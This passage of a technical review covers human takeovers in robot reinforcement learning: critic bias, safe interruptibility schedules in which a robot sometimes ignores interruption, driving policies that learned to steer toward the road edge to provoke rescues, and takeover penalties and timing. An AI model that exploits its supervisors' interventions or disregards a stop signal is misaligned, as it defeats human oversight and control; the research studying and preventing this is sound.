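*ROVE* (2026) examines this kind of critic on a humanoid robot that wipes handwriting off a board. A critic trained on plain returns estimates the average return over the whole buffer, which mixes failures with successful recoveries. In a recording containing both, its values were noisy and did not separate good moments from bad ones well. A more optimistic estimator gave the failed wipe a low value and the recovery a higher one. Human data also helped, because without it the critic overestimated the value of states in which the board was only partly clean. Including the operator's actions can therefore correct some values even if it inflates others.

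Some critics take only the state as input. Changing the stored action cannot remove the operator's influence from their value estimates, because the rewards and next states stay the same. Markgraf and colleagues proved the related result that, for one family of algorithms with such critics, the updates are identical whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy.

### The requirement of endless visits

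The convergence proofs apply to finite tables and require the robot to take every action in every state infinitely often. Takeovers prevent this. In the plug example with executed actions, the value of pushing against the rim stayed at 0 because the operator never let the robot do it. If the value had started at 2, the policy would have kept proposing the push, and no recorded step would have lowered its value. Q-learning can therefore produce a policy that needs rescue even with the right log.

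A neural network is quite likely to start with such an error because it gives similar values to similar inputs. Pushing is worth 1 when the plug is over the hole, and the camera image looks almost the same when the plug is two millimeters to the side. The network may rate pushing highly there too, and the operator prevents the failures that would correct this error.

Langlois and Everitt point out that adding random actions to the policy, the usual way to make a learner try everything, guarantees nothing here because the operator can override those actions too. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the robot sometimes ignore the interruption. In one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring it can be 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. If random exploration shrinks at the same rate and there are ten possible actions,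 the robot would try a given action that neither it nor the operator favors only about 1.4 times in the first million visits. This satisfies the theorem, but it is far too slow for a real robot, and few operators would accept a stop button that sometimes does nothing.

Continuous robot motions add another difficulty, because Q-learning must find the highest value among infinitely many possible actions. Wang and Wang warn that this search favors actions outside the data whose values are overestimated. Drawing the next action from the policy avoids the search, but a policy trained to seek high values can run into the same errors. The theory also leaves out some common methods. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely without using Q-values. They concluded that it behaves differently from all the rules they had analyzed, but did not work out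 what it converges to.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted stretches from the data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. A more promising approach is to use what the takeover reveals about the policy's action. Luo and colleagues, who developed ReF-HIL, observe that a correction stored only as ordinary data omits the operator's judgment that the robot should behave differently. In the plug example, the log of executed actions shows that shifting left worked, but not that the operator rejected the push. ReF-HIL and PACT lower the value of actions just before a takeover, which gives the robot some of the negative feedback it would otherwise get only by failing.

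## Policies that learned to provoke takeovers, and the penalties that stop them

The robot-arm studies found inflated values and slow learning, but no clear case of a policy that steers into trouble because someone will rescue it. Experiments with simulated cars produced such cases in 2021 and 2022. The researchers trained one policy with their full method and another without the part that discourages takeovers, then tested both without a supervisor.

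### A guarded car that drove at the road edge

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a car in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. An automatic guardian, made up of a trained expert driving policy and a takeover rule, supervised the learner. At every step, the guardian calculated the probability that the expert would choose the learner's action. If that probability was below a threshold, the expert's action replaced the learner's.

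The reward was the distance covered toward the destination, plus 20 for arriving, and it kept accumulating while the expert drove. Training used 100 scenes and about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The tests used 50 other scenes, with the guardian switched off.

The full method, EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), limits how often the guardian takes over. With the limit, the policy succeeded in 85% of tests, almost matching the expert's 86%. Removing the limit cut the success rate to zero across five training runs and the average total reward from 388 to 38, so the car got about a tenth as far. It drove straight toward the edge of the road, and the guardian took over extremely often during training.

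There is strong evidence that the car without the limit had learned to depend on the guardian. It failed in the one way that reliably made the guardian take over, and the same expert and amount of training produced a good driver once the limit was in place. A policy that had learned nothing would also score zero, so comparing the critic's values for steering toward the edge and away from it would make the evidence stronger.

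In theory, a critic like EGPO's should learn to ignore the guardian if the log stores executed actions. But the guardian rarely let the car drive off the road, so the critic had few such failures to learn from. EGPO's critic also has a training term that raises the value of the expert's actions, and lowers the value of the learner's, in states where the expert took over. The raised values may have spread to the states leading up to a takeover. Peng and colleagues removed this term only with the limit in place, and success was 80% without it, so its role in the collapse is unknown.

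### What a takeover should cost

The simplest remedy is a fixed penalty for each takeover. In the earlier example of two approaches to a socket, the operator takes over in 30% of careful attempts and 80% of hasty ones. Ignoring discounting of the penalty, a penalty of p changes the values to:

careful: 0.805 − 0.3p

hasty: 0.850 − 0.8p

The careful approach has the higher value once the takeover penalty p exceeds about 0.09, or 9% of the reward for success, because the hasty approach causes more takeovers.

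A penalty can also be too large. A robot that never moves earns nothing, but it may not cause any takeovers either. If the penalty p is above about 2.7, standing still scores higher than the careful approach. This threshold is lower early in training. If the policy never succeeds alone and the operator rescues 95% of its careful attempts, standing still scores higher at any penalty above about 0.78.

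EGPO avoids choosing a fixed penalty by setting a limit C on the number of steps per episode that the guardian may control. The policy then maximizes:

reward − λ · (steps under guardian control − C)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for one such step. A second critic estimates how many of these steps will follow an action, using the same kind of Bellman target as the first critic but counting guardian steps instead of reward. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high value from the first critic and a low count from the second. After each round, the program raises λ if the actual number of guardian steps exceeded C and lowers it if the number was below C.

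This adjustment can swing back and forth. Suppose the limit in the socket example is 0.5 takeovers per attempt. The hasty approach causes 0.8, so the price rises until the policy switches to the careful approach. That causes only 0.3, so the price falls and the policy switches back. A rule that only adds up past excesses makes such swings worse because it reacts late. EGPO therefore uses a PID controller, the kind of feedback rule found in many cruise controls:

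λ = K_p · δ + K_i · (sum of past δ) + K_d · (change in δ)

Here δ is the current excess over the limit, and the three K values are fixed weights. The first term makes the penalty respond to the current excess, and the last makes it respond to whether that excess is rising or falling. Without the PID controller, training became unstable and the success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

The limit also has to be strict enough. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy in the example would use the hasty approach in 40% of attempts, and its unaided success rate would be 50% instead of 70%. A limit of 0.3 would remove the hasty approach.

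### Human supervisors and late reactions

A year later, Li and colleagues replaced the automatic guardian with a person at a steering wheel, who could take over by pressing a paddle. Their method, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), uses no task reward. At each step under human control, it raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the policy proposed. These values then spread to earlier steps. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, takeovers are the only source of high values, so the policy probably has a stronger incentive to provoke them than it would with a task reward.

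HACO counters it with a cost based on the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors of steering and acceleration:

cost = 1 − (a_policy · a_human) / (‖a_policy‖ ‖a_human‖)

The penalty is 0 if the policy's action and the person's point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite, as when the policy steers fully left and the person fully right. If both steer right, the penalty is 0 even if the person steers much harder, because the formula ignores the size of the actions. A separate critic estimates the total future penalty, and the policy learns to keep it low.

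HACO bases its penalty on the angle between the policy's action and the driver's because people react late. By the time the driver presses the paddle, the policy may already be steering away from danger, and a fixed penalty would punish this correct action. HACO applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because that is when the person rejects the policy's action.

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person controlled roughly 8,300. Driving alone in 50 unseen scenes, the policy succeeded in 83% of tests. A policy trained without the takeover cost succeeded in none and, like the EGPO car, drove straight toward the edge of the road. A policy trained with a fixed cost of 1 for a takeover also succeeded in none and never left the starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers, which keep the policy from learning to drive correctly.

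Li and colleagues also tried taking over less often but for longer, which reduced success to 39.7%. HACO's penalty may contribute to this, because it is no larger for a takeover of 100 steps than for one of five, even though the longer one gives much more help. EGPO counts every step, so it penalizes long takeovers more. The result fits HIL-SERL's advice to keep corrections short, but Li and colleagues ran the test only once. The test also changed both the number and the length of takeovers, so it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

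### A replication that may not be independent

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty to this approach for disturbing the traffic behind the car. It reported the same three tests, also with one run each. The table gives each unaided success rate, with the average total reward in parentheses.

| Version | EGPO | HACO | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% (388) | 83% (349) | 85% (354) |
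| No limit or cost for takeovers | 0% (38) | 0% (85) | 2% (82) |
| Fixed takeover cost | not tested | 0% (23) | 2% (25) |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | not tested | 39.7% (220) | 39.7% (219) |

In the bottom row, the success rates agree to three digits, and the average safety costs are 0.867 and 0.865. Two separate runs with different people would normally differ more than this, since HACO's total reward varied by about 11 between repeated runs of the full method. The similarity in the two rows above is less surprising, because a car that leaves the road or never moves will score about the same every time.

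Some comparison results in HAIM-DRL also match the earlier papers exactly. For example, all three papers report a total reward of 194.06, with a standard deviation of 108.86, for Constrained Policy Optimization, an established safe-learning method. Huang and colleagues say that a participant tested both takeover strategies, so they may have done a new run. But the published numbers do not show that it was independent, so it is safer to count the 39.7% as one measurement. The collapse without a takeover cost has better support, since EGPO found it in five runs and HACO with a human supervisor, although those two studies share several researchers and a simulator.

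### Learning only from takeovers

A policy can also learn from takeovers without any reward for rescued attempts. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including the one that completed the task, so the policy gained nothing from a rescue. Under this scheme, the careful approach in the socket example would score about −0.3 and the hasty one −0.8.

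RLIF requires the operator to recognize bad actions, but not to perform the task well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision provides a poor example to copy, but the takeover still shows that something went wrong earlier. In simulation, the researchers used one value function to decide when to take over and a separate, often much weaker policy to act during the takeover. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, RLIF trained a policy that scored 108 using takeovers by an expert that scored about 15, on a scale where 100 is optimal. HG-DAgger, which copied the same expert, reached 25.

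The timing of the takeovers has to reflect how well the robot is performing. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, RLIF averaged 78 points when the expert took over after bad actions, but only 35 when takeovers came at random. RLIF with random takeovers did worse than behavior cloning, which scored 54 without any takeovers.

Luo and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the RLIF policy can fall short of the best possible policy:

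shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the judging policy, shortfall of the acting policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

The judging policy is the standard the expert uses to decide when to take over, and the acting policy is the one the expert follows afterward. The expert tolerates a loss in value of up to δ before taking over, and ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two expert policies. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.98, the last term of the bound is 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 50. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the acting policy, so RLIF has an advantage when the judging policy is better than the acting policy. The proof assumes the expert would not take over from either policy.

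On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, reaching 100% success after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It reached 95% success at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A robot that never moves would score 0 under RLIF's reward, as high as one that inserts the plug perfectly. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied this problem mathematically in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If policies may choose actions at random, the possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The expected number of takeovers is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies with the fewest expected takeovers form one face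 of the polytope.

That face is a single point if the operator takes over whenever the policy departs from the one best action, because only the best policy then avoids takeovers. It is a very large region if the operator objects to just one bad action in one state, since a huge number of policies, including useless ones, avoid that action. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an operator is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. In the socket example, a careful approach that never fails and a robot that never moves would differ by about 0.82.

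The paper that introduced RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning) tested both RLIF and RIFT on a simulated moon lander, with a supervisor that stopped the attempt if the lander descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF policy learned to stay away from the ground, which prevented stops but also prevented landing. RIFT learned to land. It starts from an earlier policy that knows something about the task, and penalizes both stops and departures from that policy. If the penalty for departures is small, RIFT does roughly what the earlier policy would do, within the limits set by the supervisor.

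EGPO's results fit this explanation. When Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward and kept the takeover limit, the policy still succeeded in 79% of tests. Their guardian compared every action with the expert's, which gave the learner much more information than a supervisor who reacts only to fast descents. The learner also had the expert's actions as examples.

Operators also make mistakes about when to step in. The effect of a missed takeover depends on whether the task has its own reward. If it does, the robot learns from the failure. If the operator in the socket example missed half of the failures, the careful approach would be worth 0.69 and the hasty one 0.51, even without a penalty. Under RLIF, which has no task reward, an uninterrupted failure scores 0, the same as a success.

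Random misses by the supervisor weaken RLIF's penalty but still leave bad actions ranked below good ones. If the supervisor misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop, the expected penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.1. Under these conditions, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of tests. RLIF succeeded in 45%, compared with 66% when the supervisor missed nothing, but its results varied too much between runs to show a steady decline. An operator who never notices a certain kind of failure would be a bigger problem, because the policy would receive no penalty for it.

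Needless takeovers can undo the benefit of a penalty. Suppose the operator loses patience and interrupts half of the careful attempts that would have succeeded. The careful approach then leads to takeovers in 65% of attempts, and the penalty has to exceed about 0.30 to favor it. If the operator interrupts more than 71% of those otherwise successful attempts, the careful approach leads to more takeovers than the hasty one, and no penalty helps. This risk is realistic, since supervisors in the Q-OIL study tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress.

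Consistently overcautious supervisors can also make a policy more cautious. When Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor object to descent speeds that the expert used, RIFT learned to land more slowly than the expert. HACO's cars also drove slowly and yielded often at intersections, which Li and colleagues attribute to people slowing the car whenever they took over.

Delays make it harder to find the action responsible for a takeover. On the lander, RLIF succeeded in 62% of tests with immediate stops, 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. RIFT stayed at about 99% throughout. These tests used simulated supervisors, and RIFT has not yet been tested with a human one.

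How the program records the end of an attempt also matters. Even without any penalty for stops, RIFT's success collapsed when the program treated a stop as the true end of the attempt. The policy then lost all later reward whenever it was stopped, so it learned to avoid stops above all else. The solution was to end the recording at the stop but still count the estimated value of the next state.

For the plug, where the only reward comes at the end, treating a takeover as the true end of the attempt could help. The two approaches would then have their unaided values of 0.572 and 0.177, provided that every takeover prevented a real failure. But if each step carries a small penalty, ending the attempt also ends the penalties, so the policy could learn to provoke a takeover to escape a difficult attempt.

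### From simulated cars to real robots

The closest hardware tests, both from September 2026, do not reproduce the collapse. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints to grasp objects, place them and open a drawer. Their method, WHIRL, learns to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step and steers the policy away from actions that make a takeover likely. The prediction affects the policy directly but is kept out of the critic's target so that the operator's habits do not distort the estimated reward.

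They tested the policies with the takeover pedal disabled and the operator present only for emergency stops. The table includes a version trained with takeovers but without WHIRL's predictive model, and another trained without takeovers.

| Task | No takeovers in training | Takeovers, no prediction | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 80% | 77% | 97% |
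| Pick and place | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| Pull a drawer | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Open, fill and close a drawer | 65% | 60% | 85% |

The middle column is the most relevant to dependence. Its policies had no penalty for takeovers, yet they worked alone about as well as policies trained without an operator to rely on. WHIRL's improvement is harder to interpret, because its model also predicts the robot's movements, the reward and the end of the attempt, and some of these predictions help train the critic. Yin and colleagues used one operator and one training run per method and task.

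*Res-HIL* tested a takeover penalty more directly on a real robot arm. It subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last action before a takeover, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so that the penalties cannot outweigh the reward of 10 for success. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator had to keep taking over throughout training.

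A policy that succeeds in 92% of tests should rarely need help, so the continuing takeovers could be a mild form of dependence. They could also come from random exploration or from an operator who stepped in too early. The penalty adds up to about 1% of the success reward per takeover, compared with the 9% needed in the socket example. That is too little to offset the gain from a large shortcut, so the penalty probably helped mainly by training the critic to recognize which actions led to trouble.

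WHIRL and Res-HIL also start with a policy trained on demonstrations, keep it fixed, and learn only corrections to it, with a penalty for large ones. This keeps the robot near behavior that already works some of the time, much as RIFT's earlier policy does. HACO, by contrast, started with no demonstrations. The EGPO car also received reward continuously while its guardian drove, but many robot tasks give reward only at the end, so a slow rescue delays it.

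The driving results show that dependence can be complete and that discouraging takeovers can prevent it, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in robots that start from demonstrations. HIL-SERL's high unaided success rates without a takeover penalty suggest that complete dependence is not the usual outcome. A closer hardware replication would train a robot from scratch with and without the penalty, keep the operator's rules the same, and check whether the unpenalized policy heads for situations where the operator used to step in.

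## How early takeovers keep failure recovery out of the data

A policy can learn to depend on rescue even without a misleading reward. If the operator straightens a plug whenever it tilts in the gripper, the plug never falls, so the cameras never record it lying on the table and nobody demonstrates how to pick it up from there.

Other data rarely supply the missing examples of recovery. People who demonstrate a task seldom get into serious trouble, and recoveries are scarce even in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. A safety filter that stops a robot short of a collision keeps near-collision states out of the data, much as early takeovers do.

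### Mild and serious trouble

Suppose a robot gets into mild trouble, such as letting the plug tilt, in 40% of its tasks. It recovers 80% of the time. Otherwise the trouble becomes serious and the plug ends up on the table, which happens in 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% of tasks.

One operator always steps in at mild trouble. In 1,000 training tasks, this operator takes over 400 times, and the plug never falls to the table. The trained policy has no data on serious trouble, so the 8% of tasks that reach it all fail. Another operator waits until the plug has fallen, then steers the arm to pick it up. If these recordings teach the policy to recover from 70% of such falls, its failure rate is 0.08 × 0.30 = 2.4%.

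| | Early operator | Patient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in mild trouble, per 1,000 tasks | 400 | 0 |
| Takeovers in serious trouble, per 1,000 tasks | 0 | 80 |
| Unaided failure rate after training | 8% | 2.4% |
| Chance of 20 unaided tasks in a row without failure | 19% | 62% |

The last row is the failure-free share raised to the 20th power, 0.92²⁰ and 0.976²⁰. A gap of 5.6 percentage points per task becomes large for a robot that has to work through a shift alone. The assisted success rate would not show this gap, because both operators rescue every attempt during training.

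The example is unfair to the early operator because it holds the policy's handling of mild trouble fixed, although the early operator collects 400 demonstrations of how to handle it. If these raise recovery from mild trouble from 80% to 94%, only 2.4% of tasks reach serious trouble, and the two policies fail equally often. The same happens if the policy learns to avoid mild trouble more often, so that it drifts into it in 12% of tasks instead of 40%. Early takeovers may therefore be enough if the trained policy stays out of serious trouble.

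Such a policy still has no way to recover when a change in conditions gets it into trouble. If a more slippery plug later causes serious trouble in 10% of tasks for both policies, the early operator's policy fails in all of those tasks, while the patient operator's policy fails in 3% of tasks overall.

### When operators step in

Real operators fall between these two. In the 24 training runs of the Q-OIL study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. That is later than the first poor movement, but a stalled robot often hasn't yet done anything that is hard to undo.

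This finding may be partly due to the instructions, which told participants to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The participants also knew how to steer robots remotely and had no hardware to protect, so they may have waited longer than they would have beside a real arm. Their timing was still hard to predict. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the takeover steps in data it had not seen, but only about one in six of the steps it flagged was a takeover.

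Many corrections were also no better than the robot's own action, and 30.1% of takeover segments left the robot further from the goal than before. These mistakes may accidentally add some serious failures to the data. For example, if an operator knocks the plug over and then picks it up, the log contains a recovery that a more skillful operator would not have needed.

Other operators take over when they expect a failure. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025), a robot scooped rice from one bowl into another while a person stood by with a virtual-reality controller and took over when the robot entered or approached an undesirable state. In one sequence, the operator saw that the spoon was about to spill, tipped the rice into the bowl and handed control back. The computer also saved the camera images and robot positions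 from just before the takeover, which show how the trouble began but not the spill that would have followed.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, automated part of the work of anticipating failures. A network learns to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's. If the robot's behavior looks unlike the expert's for a set number of steps in a row, the program halts the robot and prompts the person to say whether the robot is going to fail. If the person says yes, they steer the robot to a state from which they believe the policy can finish the task. The person can also stop the robot without a prompt.

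The number of steps starts at 20, or 2 seconds, and adjusts to the person's answers. Each false alarm raises it by one, and each failure that the program misses lowers it by three. The number settles where there are about three false alarms for every miss, which favors stopping early. Ablett and colleagues chose this ratio because a miss forces the person to react quickly, while a false alarm only requires permission to continue.

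Stopping early also makes it hard to know whether the stop was necessary. During training, an alarm counts as correct if the person agrees with it, and nobody finds out what the robot would have done if left alone. In the example above, 320 of the early operator's 400 takeovers interrupt a robot that would have recovered by itself. To check their predictor, Ablett and colleagues had to let saved policies run to success or failure 200 times. In one stage of training they analyzed, the predictor needed roughly 3 to 5 seconds of suspicious behavior to predict failures correctly more often than not, and the tasks lasted only 7 or 8 seconds. To be sure a takeover is necessary, an operator has to wait through much of the attempt.

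Many takeovers come late without anyone planning it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated cars in traffic. Several times the person didn't react in time. Other times they saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would correct itself, and sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a 2026 study of people who physically grasped a robot to correct it, also found many very late corrections. An operator who always steps in while trouble is still mild is therefore an extreme case, and ordinary inattention probably supplies some of the data that such an operator would leave out.

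### The case for stepping in early

The most obvious reason to take over early is to prevent damage. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, the operator took about 2 seconds to react. A car at 10 meters per second covers 20 meters in that time, so a driver who waits for serious trouble may act too late. Some groups deliberately keep dangerous states out of training. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes an emergency reset for a robot that is in danger or hopelessly stuck. The operator declares the attempt a failure and the scene starts over, which also protects the hardware.

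Waiting also makes recovery harder. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) tested a program that guides a pretrained robot policy back to familiar states after a deliberate disturbance in simulation. Attempts succeeded 73.3% of the time when the guidance started at the planned moment and 58.3% of the time when it started 40 steps later. In *ARMADA* (2025), where a robot had to hang a mug on a holder, a mug that missed could fall and land on its side, and the task was then difficult even for human operators. If the patient operator in the example could rescue only half of the fallen plugs, the other half would add failures to the data without recoveries.

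Early takeovers can also be very good training data. Ingelhag and colleagues compared policies trained on equal numbers of recordings, which were either all full demonstrations or a mix of full demonstrations and takeovers. Each policy had ten 45-second trials.

| Training data | Average rice moved | Total recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 4.0 g | 272 s |
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 g | 574 s |
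| 20 demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 35.4 g | 378 s |
| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 g | 869 s |
| 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 49.2 g | 466 s |

With 60 recordings, the mixture moved 20% more rice after about half as much recording time. In one trial, the policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved its spoon outside the target bowl and stayed stuck there until time ran out. In the same trial, the policy with 40 takeovers never reached a state where it would have needed an operator. Early takeovers are supposed to work this way, by helping the policy avoid trouble so that it doesn't have to recover. The trials do not show what it would have done with its spoon already outside the bowl.

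Zhu and colleagues varied the takeover delay using a simulated humanoid and a computer expert. The expert took over when the total difference between its actions and the policy's recent actions passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. The researchers trained policies with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Episodes ended early about three times as often for policies trained with long delays as for those trained with short ones.

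This is good evidence that late takeovers can be worse for overall performance. Zhu and colleagues explain it with a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the policy learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Early takeovers probably improved the handling of mild trouble more than late takeovers improved the handling of serious trouble. The humanoid task also favors early takeovers because, in the standard version, an attempt ends when the humanoid falls, so a policy gains nothing from knowing how to get up.

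Late corrections can teach a robot to make recovery motions it doesn't need. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared policies trained on corrections made before an error with policies trained on corrections made after one. The second group more often performed recovery-like motions when nothing had gone wrong, in every combination of task and number of demonstrations. The count covered only successful attempts, so it shows wasted motion but not whether the same policies handled real errors better. In HACO's driving simulation, fewer and longer takeovers cut unaided success by more than half, although that test changed more than the timing of takeovers.

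An operator can follow different rules on different attempts. Zhu and colleagues' method learns a cost for each action from the takeovers and their delays, and it can also use attempts that nobody supervised. On a simulated highway, adding unsupervised attempts, including ones that ended in crashes, reduced the share of test drives that ended early from 50% to 34%. Some of that gain may come from simply having more data. Because the unsupervised attempts contain no rescues, the policy can learn from them which actions lead to a crash, but not how an expert would get out of a skid.

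### Tests of timing and of unaided recovery

Some robot researchers do tell their operators to hold back. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, warn that stepping in at every minor mistake can slow training by making the policy "overly reliant on human assistance". Their operators followed written rules:

- Complete the task by hand in the first three to five attempts.
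- After that, when the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until time runs out.
- If it goes badly wrong twice at the same place, step in at the earliest sign of that error in the next attempt.
- After five failed attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The researchers admit that people cannot follow these rules strictly. They used the rules for every method they tested and did not compare them with earlier takeovers, so the warning is based on experience rather than measurement.

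In one test of unaided recovery, the researchers moved a trash bin just as the gripper approached its lid. The policy trained with HG-DAgger closed the lid in 93% of undisturbed trials but only 7% of disturbed ones. SiLRI, the researchers' own reinforcement-learning method, fell from 100% to 93%. SiLRI also did best under disturbance on three other tasks, succeeding in 47% to 80% of trials, while HG-DAgger reached 27% on each. Since the operators followed the same rules, these gaps mainly reflect the learning methods.

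The results suggest that waiting longer before taking over helps some methods more than others. SiLRI learns from all of the robot's steps, so it can learn which actions fail from an attempt that runs until time is up. HG-DAgger learns only from demonstrations and takeovers, so the same attempt adds nothing to its data. To teach recovery to a method that only imitates, the operator has to let the problem develop and then demonstrate how to recover from it.

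Timing can also matter for a reason unrelated to missing states. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that decides when to call an expert, who then finishes the task. They compared policies trained on equal numbers of expert actions and found that the moment of takeover strongly affected how much a policy improved. They attribute this to early takeovers filling the data with movements the policy already performs well. Suppose only the last 20 steps of a 100-step task are difficult, and the budget is 1,000 expert actions. Takeovers at the start give 10 examples of the difficult part, while takeovers at step 80 give 50, so waiting would help even if the robot never got into serious trouble.

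Their method adjusts the timing after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the robot asks for help earlier next time. If the policy would have made nearly the same first movements as the expert, the robot asks later. This rule is meant to time requests for the start of the difficult part. It also counts an undone movement as a sign that the robot asked too late, so it would reduce the number of recoveries recorded.

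*TILDE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery more directly. The researchers replaced the operator with a large pretrained policy, the teacher. The student was a policy of the same design without the teacher's pretraining on robot actions. When a monitoring program detected no progress for a set time, the teacher took over from the student. The student then learned from its own attempts and the teacher's recoveries. The researchers placed a dishcloth-folding robot in 12 predefined error states and let each policy try to recover.

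The student trained only on human demonstrations recovered from 4 of the 12 states, and the one trained with TILDE recovered from 8. Another version, trained on what the teacher would have done in the states the student reached but not on the recoveries the teacher carried out, recovered from 5. This ordering fits the idea that a policy needs whole recoveries in its training data. But with only 12 states, two equally good policies would show a gap at least as large as the one between 4 and 8 about one time in five. Lu and colleagues also discarded every attempt that the teacher failed to rescue, so the worst states stayed out of the data even with a teacher that waits before taking over.

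The 4 recoveries came from a policy trained without any recovery data, whereas the plug example assumed that such a policy always fails in serious trouble. If it instead recovered in a third of these cases, and the patient operator's policy in two thirds, the unaided failure rates would be 5.3% and 2.7%. The chances of completing 20 tasks in a row without failure would be 33% and 58%. This difference is still large, but much smaller than the one between 19% and 62%.

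None of these experiments isolates the effect of early takeovers on unaided recovery. The humanoid study varied when operators took over but measured only ordinary performance. The dishcloth test used the same takeover rule throughout, so its recovery results compare kinds of training data, not takeover timing. To settle the question, an experiment would need to start from one policy, collect equal amounts of early and late corrections, train a new policy on each set, and test both without operator help from the same states of serious trouble.

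*FailPoint-X* (2026) provides most of what this comparison needs, in simulation. It collected 1,805 usable failures by running a fixed policy without human help. It also saved the simulator's state and the robot's earlier actions, so a person can take over from exactly the recorded failure, and other policies can be tested on failures they never saw in training. The early half of the comparison would require the person to take over at an earlier point in the same attempts.

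## Collecting recovery behavior on purpose

Operators usually take over to save an attempt, so the data contain a recovery only if saving the attempt happens to require one. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made recovery the purpose of the takeover. RaC, short for recovery and correction, adds rounds of takeovers and retraining after ordinary imitation learning. Operators follow two rules once they have control.

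### Back up first, then correct

A recovery segment is a series of actions that brings the robot from a failing state back to one that resembles the demonstrations. A correction segment advances the current step of the task. If a robot misses a shirt's collar with the hanger, pulling the hanger back is the recovery and then inserting it is the correction.

RaC's first rule is that every takeover must contain a recovery followed by a correction. Operators without this rule mostly skip the recovery. On a simulated assembly task, they recorded between three and ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. Operators who followed the rule recorded one or two frames of correction per frame of recovery.

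Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries too. In a 1% sample of the DROID collection, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in 3.68% of the recordings and at least one correction in 16.58%.

A skilled operator can often steer a crooked hanger straight into the collar. This saves time but is hard to imitate, because each way the hanger can be crooked needs its own precise motion, and the data contain few examples of each. Backing out takes roughly the same motion in all these cases and needs little precision, because any position within a fairly large region will do. From there, the policy can use the insertion shown in every demonstration. To help operators find that region, a program overlays a heat map on their camera view, showing where the grippers spent the most time during the demonstrations.

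This reasoning is plausible, but the experiments compare whole data sets and do not measure how easily a policy learns each kind of segment. The reasoning also holds only if backing up makes the scene familiar again, which it does when a hanger is beside a collar but not when a shirt is on the floor.

### Ending the attempt with the takeover

The second rule is to stop the attempt as soon as the takeover ends. In one of RaC's tasks, a robot picks up a spatula, scoops up a burger and puts it in a takeout box. If the attempt continues after the operator corrects a bad grasp of the spatula, the policy practices scooping with the operator's neat grip. When it works alone, it will have to scoop with its own, less tidy grip. Under the second rule, it practices scooping only in attempts where it picked up the spatula without help.

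Hu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why the rule helps. On the simulated task, success rose faster with more data when attempts ended after the takeover than when they continued, even if operators did not follow the first rule. Ending early also leaves more of the recording budget for the first steps, on which all later ones depend. But someone has to reset the scene after every takeover, and the policy gets little training on the last steps until it can reach them alone.

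Besides the human segments, RaC trains on the original demonstrations and on attempts the policy completed without a takeover. It excludes the policy's actions from all other attempts, so it never trains on the mistake that led to a takeover. Like HG-DAgger, it uses no reward, so training cannot assign value to a rescue.

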